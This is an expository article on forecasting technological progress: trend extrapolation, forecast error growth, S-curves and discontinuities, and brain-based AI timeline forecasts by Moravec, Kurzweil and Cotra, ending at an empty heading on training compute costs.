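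Production often grows unevenly, but cumulative production grows much more smoothly because each year's output is added to a total built up over many years. For DRAM, the standard deviation of yearly growth on the logarithmic scale was 0.25 for production and 0.13 for cumulative production. This smoothness makes it hard to tell Wright's law and Moore's Law apart. If Wright's law is true, it can clearly outperform Moore's Law only when cumulative production grows unevenly, because only then can a forecaster see how cost responds to production.

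Lafond and colleagues made their Wright's law forecasts using actual production figures for the years being forecast, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, these forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's Law.

The two laws give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. If the production of solar panels suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would imply that costs would fall faster too, while Moore's Law would imply no change in the rate of decline. Wright's law therefore appeals to governments that want to make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. However, the correlation between production and cost does not show that production causes the fall in cost. Lower prices also increase demand, so falling costs probably cause some of the growth in production.

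Data on performance seem to favour Moore's Law. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) quotes a 2016 study by Magee and co-authors, who looked at record-breaking designs in 28 technological domains and judged Moore's exponential "more fundamental" than Wright's law. Wright's law may work better for a single design in a single factory. Lafond and colleagues report that the same study found exponential improvement even in domains where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. The cost hindcasts could not test this properly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost all their series.

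### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know in advance how far off a forecast was likely to be. Instead of fitting a line, they treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year − a + shock.

The drift is the average yearly decline a. The shock is a random disturbance, and its standard deviation K is the technology's yearly volatility.

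If costs scatter around a fixed trend line, a bad year has no lasting effect, because costs return to the line afterwards. In a random walk, a bad year permanently raises the level from which later progress starts, so the forecaster should extend the trend from the latest cost rather than from the line. Nagy and colleagues used the fixed line to forecast solar costs. Those costs had recently risen because materials had become more expensive, so the forecast began with a sharp one-year drop back to the line.

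The error in a random-walk forecast has two sources. New shocks accumulate, and after t years their variance is t × K². The forecaster has also estimated the drift from a limited record. With m yearly changes in the data, the variance of that estimate is K²/m. The same mistake in the drift repeats every year, so after t years it contributes t² × K²/m. Adding the two and taking the square root gives

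typical error = K × √(t + t²/m).

The table shows the typical error as a multiple of yearly volatility.

| Yearly changes in the data (m) | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 33 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Drift known exactly | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

A longer record of past data hardly improves a three-year forecast but almost halves the error of a 20-year forecast. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, uncertainty about the rate of progress adds more to the error than the accumulated shocks do.

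These figures apply when the volatility is known. A forecaster with only five yearly changes also has to estimate the volatility from them, which doubles the average squared error when errors are measured relative to that estimate.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They usually gave the method only six years of data, or five yearly changes, to make as many forecasts as possible. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

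Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to correlated shocks, meaning that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. In their extended model, each year's disturbance consists of a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. Setting θ to 0.63 reproduced the errors well at nearly every horizon. For long records and horizons, this multiplies the squared error by

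(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²) ≈ 1.9,

and the typical error by about 1.4.

But Farmer and Lafond chose this value to match the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25. The correlation may therefore reflect something else, such as occasional changes in the rate of progress. They could not determine whether their model was correctly specified because most of the series were too short.

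Their forecast for solar panels shows how much this matters. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The record had 33 yearly changes, an average decline of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. By 2030, 17 years later, the expected decline is 1.7 on the logarithmic scale, which gives a median price of about 15 cents. With uncorrelated shocks the typical error is

0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.76.

The price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 only if the forecast were wrong by at least 2.2 times the typical error, which has a probability of a little over 1%. Correlated shocks leave the median forecast unchanged but raise the typical error to about 1.03 and the probability to about 5%, the figure that Farmer and Lafond give.

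They also found that adding older data kept improving accuracy, up to a record of 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. They found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few series were long enough to check.

### Why early data cannot distinguish an exponential from an S-curve

Many processes grow exponentially at first and then level off, so that a plot of them looks like a stretched S. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why it is so hard to see the slowdown coming. In the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is

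k × (1 − y/L),

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its initial rate. At 10% of the ceiling it runs at 90%, and halfway up at 50%.

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it first followed. The five data points Moore used in 1965 deviated from their fitted line by up to 14%, so noise of that size could easily hide the slowdown, even though the ceiling would be only 3.3 doublings away.

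More precise measurements would help if growth were logistic, but usually nobody knows the exact shape of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are perfect exponentials until they reach half their ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 1 and another with a ceiling of 5 are identical until the lower one reaches 0.5. Before that point, a forecaster could not identify the right curve even with infinitely many error-free measurements.

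The first buyers of a new product are usually enthusiasts. If most people buy for different reasons, early sales give no information about how many will eventually buy. A forecaster can still fit a logistic curve to those sales and estimate a ceiling, but the estimate's precision comes from the assumed formula.

Such fits also tend to place the turning point too close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept growing, and later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed study predicted that COVID-19 cases would peak that October and that total infections would reach 14.12 million. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues were writing, the total was at least ten times as high.

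*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, describes the same bias in curve-fitting software, which flattens the curve as early and as low as its settings allow. It advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that a logistic curve fitted to early and middle data left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. Sceptics are right that no exponential lasts forever, but they can't use this fact alone to predict when one will end.

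A long exponential can also consist of many S-curves. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that exponential growth in computing continues because companies jump to a new technology when the current one reaches diminishing returns. If a new technology with ten times the ceiling of the last one took over every five years, each would level off, but the best available performance would climb in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, with small ripples. It would double about every 18 months.

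That line depends on new technologies replacing old ones regularly. If the next technology arrives two years late, progress stalls for about two years. If its ceiling is three times as high instead of ten times, the average slope over the next five years is roughly halved. The past data would look the same in every case, so the forecaster has to investigate what the next technology is and whether it will be ready.

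Replacements can also come faster or bring larger gains, which makes progress accelerate. The working paper *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six long series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which began in the nineteenth century. It reports that statistical tests rejected a plain exponential in all six. Progress accelerated over these long periods, so a constant doubling time was only an approximation for shorter stretches.

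### Trends that slowed, stopped or jumped

Even within computing, many trends have not kept a steady pace. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) collected examples in response to popular claims that every information technology improves exponentially. The number of computations per dollar was still growing exponentially when they wrote, but progress in memory had slowed. DRAM capacity quadrupled every three years until 1998, then doubled every two years, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The cost of SRAM, a faster type of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after that.

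The DRAM slowdown was large, but it would have fallen within the random-walk model's error range. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DRAM fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year, or about sixfold over four years. Suppose the cost only halved between 2006 and 2010, in line with the single doubling of capacity. Extending the old trend would then have given a forecast of a third of the actual cost. DRAM prices are so volatile that the model's typical four-year error, with correlated shocks, is nearly as large, at a factor of 2.8.

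A trend can break for reasons unrelated to the technology, as happened with hard drives. Their cost per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and were still comparatively flat in 2014.

Expert plans did not always make forecasts more accurate either. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the chip industry's 2002 roadmap to project processor clock speeds up to 2016. As Muehlhauser and Rieber point out, actual speeds fell well short. The people who wrote the roadmap had better information than almost anyone, but their clock speed forecast was about as wrong as a simple extrapolation.

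Progress can also suddenly outpace a trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden advances in 38 historical trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

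Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years. Many of these were doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear, so AI Impacts made a separate count of jumps that clearly departed from a well-established trend. Its paper *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress. They include the atomic bomb, which AI Impacts credits with about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive, and a superconducting material found in 1987, which it credits with 140 years.

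Large, clear jumps appeared in 32% of the trends but made up only 1.4% of new data points. Both figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Two of the trends came from AI: the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. The image-recognition result is weak because there were only two earlier years of contest data to compare it with.

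The size of a jump also depends on which curve the forecaster was extending. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises. Some apparent breaks therefore appear because the forecaster chose the wrong curve, and a slowly accelerating trend will produce more of them.

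### How far the results carry over to AI

The hindcasts probably make trend extrapolation look more reliable than it would be for AI, partly because they favour technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies because costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. These included crude oil, maize and nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through those records could not have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test on random halves of the remaining 53 and got similar results, but this does not correct for removing the other 13.

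The database was selective even before that. It draws on published studies of cost declines, and Lafond and colleagues think it probably has a strong sample bias. Technologies that companies abandoned early, such as the Intel CCD memory that misled Moore in 1975, would often have lacked the ten years of data that Nagy and colleagues required. Similarly, people choose AI trends to extrapolate because the quantity has already grown fast for several years.

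On the other hand, Farmer and Lafond expect that better data would have produced smaller forecast errors. The data mix costs with prices and ignore changes in quality, which have been enormous for products like televisions.

The relevance of the results also depends on which AI trend is being extended. The price-performance of AI chips is closest to what the hindcasts tested, since it is also a cost per unit. Training compute is more like production, because it depends on how much companies decide to spend. Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they gave no error estimates for production.

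The cost data include no close equivalent to measures of what AI systems can do. Magee and co-authors studied 28 domains, and their results suggest that performance often improves exponentially too. But performance may jump more easily than cost. The atomic bomb released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that it made explosive energy cheaper.

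AI records are also short. METR's time-horizon series, for example, covered about six years when METR first published it. Adding more models from the same six years helps less than it seems to, because in a random walk the estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last values. Only a longer record makes that estimate more accurate. A forecaster who instead fits a line and treats each model's deviation from it as independent will get a narrower error range with every new model, even if the underlying rate is no better known.

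Farmer and Lafond's results allow a rough estimate of what this means for dates. Across their technologies, volatility rose with the speed of improvement, and for fast-improving ones it was about three quarters of the yearly rate. Dividing the error in the level by the rate of progress converts it into an error in years:

error in the date ≈ 0.76 × √(t + t²/m) years.

The error in a forecast date does not depend on how fast the technology improves. A forecast based on six year-to-year changes is typically off by about 1.6 years for an event three years away and 3.9 years for one ten years away. Correlated shocks raise these errors to about two and five years.

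This estimate extrapolates beyond the data. The fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, had a logarithmic rate of 0.84 a year, while a quantity that doubles every seven months grows at 1.19 a year. AI trends might be steadier for their speed than those of older technologies, but a six-year record is too short to establish that.

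## Forecasts that compared computer power with the brain: Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra

The price of computation resembles the cost series that Farmer and Lafond tested, and people have extrapolated it to forecast AI since the 1970s. They used an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs as the threshold for human-level AI, then extended the trend in price-performance to find the year in which that much computation would become affordable.

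Suppose the brain performs C operations a second, a given budget buys c operations a second today, and price-performance doubles every T years. The wait is then

t = T × log₂(C/c) years.

The formula only gives a date for when the hardware will be ready. To get a date for AI, the forecaster must also assume that the software will be ready at about the same time.

### Moravec's moving date

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this comparison four times in about 25 years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists the results:

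| Forecast made | Brain, operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

He got the first figure by counting switching operations in the brain. Later he started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job he could best compare with a computer program. The calculation in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, runs as follows:

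- The retina looks for edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Data on the retina cannot show which method is right, or whether the rest of the brain works enough like a retina for either method to be right.

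Most of the delay comes from the smaller budget, and only a small part from the rising brain estimate. In 1974 Moravec calculated that the cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the estimate from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds ten years, and cutting the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds another 32. Together they account for 42 of the 46 years between his first date and his last. He originally imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and when nobody paid for one, he waited for the hardware to become cheap enough for ordinary laboratories. His first two forecasts were never tested because they depended on funding that never came.

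### Kurzweil's 2029 and the hardware record

In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He combined this estimate with Moore's Law to predict human-level AI in 2029 (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*). He has kept that date, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He predicts that what he calls the Singularity will come in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In 2010 he scored his past predictions as 86% accurate, though some independent estimates were much lower.

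Kurzweil knew that manufacturers could not shrink transistors forever. He therefore extrapolated a broader trend, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. He traced this trend through a century and five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits, and expected carbon nanotubes to be the sixth kind.

The hardware forecasts can be checked separately from the forecasts about AI. Grace (2015) compared measured prices with a graph that Moravec drew in 1997. The graph implied that a billion floating-point operations a second would cost about $1 in 2015, but she measured a price of about $3, an error of 1.6 doublings after 18 years.

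In a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book in *The Spectator*, David Honigmann wrote that a dollar bought 12 million computations a second in 2005 and about 48 billion at the time of his review. That 4,000-fold increase amounts to one doubling roughly every 19 months. At the later price, $1,000 bought 4.8 × 10¹³ computations a second, about half of what Moravec thought a brain needs, and one more doubling would reach his figure around 2026. Sources count an "operation" in different ways, so a factor of two means little here, but Moravec's hardware date of about 2030 looks good.

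Kurzweil's larger brain estimate makes his target harder to reach. In 2024 a machine with 10¹⁶ operations a second would have cost about $208,000, and at the same rate of progress the price would not fall to $1,000 until about 2036. A company could easily afford one well before 2029, though, so whether the hardware is late depends on the buyer's budget.

Moravec's forecast has held up less well on AI itself. He assumed that human-level robots would arrive when cheap hardware did. But in March 2025, when the hardware was within about one doubling of his target, Erdil wrote that AI systems would still do very poorly on any good test of robotics. The date Kurzweil forecast, 2029, has not arrived yet.

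### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a system comparable to the brain, rather than to run one, as Moravec and Kurzweil had. Training takes much more computation, and it was what AI developers mostly paid for when she wrote. She was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and wanted to forecast when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI. She defined this as a model that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it.

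In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than biology. She then made six estimates, which she called anchors, of the compute needed to train such a model.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the billion or so seconds it takes a person to reach the age of 32. Cotra raised this figure about a thousandfold, partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

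At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, with 10⁴ FLOP a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over about a billion years, or 10¹⁶ seconds in her rounding, this gives

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three anchors in between use a formula for training neural networks:

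training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per training example × number of examples.

Each second is "subjective", meaning the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs a company may wait months. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴.

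For the medium-horizon anchor, a typical value of the middle term is 3 × 10⁴ seconds, or about nine hours. Her median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP then implies about 10¹⁴ examples:

10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴.

In the genome anchor, the model computes as fast as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The table combines Cotra's weights with the medians in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report.

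| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
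| None | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Each anchor is a wide probability distribution around its median. Cotra ruled out values below about 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. Training AlphaStar cost around $1 million, and she argued that if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already.

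Cotra explains her weights, but they are judgements and are not derived from data. She thought it about 80% likely that the amount of computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and said she could see how someone else might put the probability at a third. The three anchors that require the least computation have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings this to 65%, so the median of the whole distribution falls within the medium-horizon range.

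To turn FLOP into dates, she needed three trends, starting from 2025:

- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. This would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- **Hardware price.** A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of about a million.
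- **Algorithms.** The compute needed to train a given model would halve every two to three years, also up to a limit.

Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she shared the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

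### From one anchor to a date

The medium-horizon anchor shows how much the growth rates matter. It requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic progress halves that requirement every two and a half years, it falls to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP by 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The requirement is about 19 million times larger, a gap of 24.2 doublings.

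Spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, and hardware and algorithms add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, the gap closes after 18.6 years, in about 2044. The next table shows the results when only the rate of algorithmic progress changes, first halved and then doubled.

| Compute needed halves every | Gap in 2025, in doublings | Doublings a year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25.2 | 1.1 | 2048 |
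| 2.5 years | 24.2 | 1.3 | 2044 |
| 15 months | 22.2 | 1.7 | 2038 |

The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and algorithmic progress, which would make the dates somewhat later. Halving the rate delays the date by only four years, because spending and hardware keep growing as before, while doubling the rate brings it forward by almost six.

Choosing a different anchor can change the forecast more. The evolution anchor is almost 22 doublings above the medium-horizon anchor, which adds 17 years at 1.3 doublings a year.

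### Why Cotra's dates moved

Cotra's own median was about 2050 when she published the report, close to the model's. She moved it to 2040 in her 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. By then she was picturing a somewhat lower bar, AI that could automate research and development, and she thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough. In the example above, replacing the medium horizon with the short one cuts the requirement by a factor of 300 and brings the date forward by about six years.

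The largest error turned out to be in algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog of the writer Scott Alexander, draws on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware prices were fairly close. But she had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 3. Her assumptions implied that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. (Growth in the example is slower still, at 2.5-fold, probably because it starts after the rapid scale-up that Cotra expected between 2020 and 2025.)

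Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months until 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but could not yet do so for a transformative task. However, Astral Codex Ten explains that later research pointed to faster algorithmic progress on hard tasks at the frontier, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

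Assuming threefold yearly progress from 2020 moves the example's date from 2044 to 2032. If effective compute then grows 10.7-fold a year, the date becomes 2030. The researcher Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model that includes AI speeding up its own development. Its median was 2043 before Crox put in the measured rates, which also gave 2030.

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed a related weakness early on. Cotra gave the required compute a very wide distribution but entered the growth rates as single values, so her results, including a probability of less than 10% for transformative AI by 2030, looked more certain than they were. Much of the missing uncertainty was about how fast algorithms would improve.

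### Whether enough hardware is enough

In the early 1970s Moravec argued with his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, about whether the field lacked hardware or ideas. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, and he joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the problem was hardware. He later pointed out that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades. When their speed rose a hundredfold in the 1990s, robots began to do things like drive long distances at speed.

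The economist John Quiggin raised a different problem in *Singularity draft review* (2005), his review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He accepted that computing power was still growing quickly but doubted that results would improve in proportion. In weather forecasting, for example, each further step in accuracy can take many times the computation of the previous one. If most problems eventually become like this, an exponential fall in the price of computation will produce only linear progress. He also suspected that software would waste much of the gain.

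Quiggin's second argument concerned demand. If the price of computation halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same as before. Computing's share of the economy grows if they buy more than that and shrinks if they buy less. Quiggin thought demand had grown only slightly more than was needed to keep spending level. An economic transformation of the kind Kurzweil predicted would require demand to keep growing faster than prices fell.

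Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil in the comments, replying that the trend had held for a century across five technologies and that the physical limits of computation were still immensely far away. He answered the worry that hardware progress would stop, but not Quiggin's main point, which was about what people can do with the hardware.

Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, and joked in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He reposted it again in November. In the new introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he describes one future in which AI agents take over the economy and another in which AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves most others largely unaffected. He found the second slightly more plausible at the time, though he said no one can tell for sure. In that future, he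 said, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres.

His first argument has held up less well than his second. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics. Better algorithms and more compute made all three possible within a decade. The question of demand is still open. It matters for the forecasts because Cotra's dates depend on spending that doubles every two years, and companies will stop increasing their spending if customers do not pay for the results.

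Erdil also gives a careful version of the case for hardware. He uses the brain as evidence that four things are together enough for any task a person can do: about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to run, 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a human lifetime of data, and a learning algorithm compact enough for the genome to encode. Frontier models passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training around 2023, and for most tasks developers now have everything on the list except the algorithm. This is strong evidence against the view that human-level AI arrives as soon as hardware matches the brain.

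Erdil then treats the search for the algorithm as a computing problem too. Evolution found it using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and he guesses that developers had used a total of between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by early 2025. He assumes that the amount required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the developers' total and evolution's. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 or more orders, which gives a probability of about 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends almost entirely on treating every order of magnitude as equally likely, which is a way of expressing ignorance. Still, Erdil does estimate the probability that the software will be ready, whereas Moravec assumed it would be.

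### Whether the brain is the right yardstick

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that the amount of computation used by a brain or by evolution is a very poor guide to what an AI will need, because engineers will not build it the same way. He expected researchers to find a new method that no estimate of steady algorithmic progress would capture. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) covers his criticism, including an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy in which he says of such estimates: "It's never worked. It's never going to work." He predicted that when AI was two years away, someone would still be publishing a brain-based estimate that it was 30 years away.

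Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. Cotra had asked when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model, without claiming that they would build it that way. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argued that the method is useful for setting limits. If brute force would work by some date, a cleverer method can only make AI arrive earlier.

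This is a good defence of the later part of Cotra's distribution but a weaker one of the early part, since an upper limit on the date is no reason to put only 8% on AI arriving by 2030. Cotra did treat the model's output as a forecast. She said it was roughly close to her overall view at the time, and she thought the model overestimated the chance of very early dates because it ignored unforeseen obstacles such as regulation.

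Epoch AI later made a forecast that did not use the brain as a reference point. It used a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data, to estimate how much compute a model would need before experts could no longer tell its scientific writing from a person's. The median date was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. The forecast also assumed faster growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency than Cotra had, so its earlier date is weak evidence about whether her anchors were too high.

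So far developers have not needed the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. Astral Codex Ten points out that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and that her framework held up better than her numerical estimates. Yudkowsky was probably closer on the dates. He had argued that if the current approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a faster one first, so a median around 2050 was too late either way.

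Astral Codex Ten also argues that the short-horizon anchor has failed, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and are moving through tasks that take hours, without being transformative. This confuses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, with Cotra's effective horizon, which measures how much experience each training example needs. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do software tasks that take people hours, which if anything favours her short-horizon anchor.

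### The forecasts in late 2026

The hardware predictions have done well, including Cotra's. Epoch AI estimated that a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2023, two years before Cotra expected it. But much of the growth in AI computing came from higher spending, and the resulting enormous machines resemble the project Moravec proposed in 1974 more than the personal computer he was waiting for in the 1990s.

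Forecasts of AI itself are harder to score. According to Astral Codex Ten, most current estimates for human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so Kurzweil's 2029 is at the early end and Cotra's original median is later than that range. Many of those estimates extend the same trends in compute and algorithms. Cotra's corrected model also gives 2030, which shows that the forecasters now agree about their inputs, but they could all still be wrong about what the compute will achieve.

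The forecasts also differ in what they predict. Cotra's more precise definition of transformative AI requires it to raise the world economy's growth rate to 20% to 30% a year, from 2% to 3% now. An AI that met Kurzweil's description in 2029 could still be years away from having that effect, so her original date of around 2050 may prove more accurate than it now seems.

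## Growth in training compute since OpenAI's 2018 estimate

Cotra's dates depended on how quickly developers would scale up their training runs. The best-known measurement of that growth had come out two years before her report. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), first published as *AI and Compute*, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 300,000-fold. According to the original text, which AI Impacts reproduces, it would have grown only 12-fold if it had doubled every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's Law.

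### How OpenAI measured the trend

OpenAI counted the compute of single training runs because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they worked from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved.

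AlexNet, for example, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs). Each could perform at most 0.00158 petaflop/s, where one petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that the chips reached a third of that:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine running at one petaflop/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Counting AlexNet's operations directly gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, which agreed well with the result of the other method. AlphaGo Zero, at the other end of the series, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained the program to play Go and published it in October 2017.

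OpenAI aimed for each estimate to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. A threefold error is only 1.6 of the 18 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so the measured rate was fairly reliable.

Much of the growth came from a one-time move of AI training from ordinary workstations into data centres. Until 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs, and in the next two years the largest runs used 10 to 100. New methods then let developers spread a run over many more chips. The hardware for the largest runs still cost less than $10 million, but further growth would require much higher spending. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but cautioned against being confident that it would stop soon.

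### Early warnings about the cost

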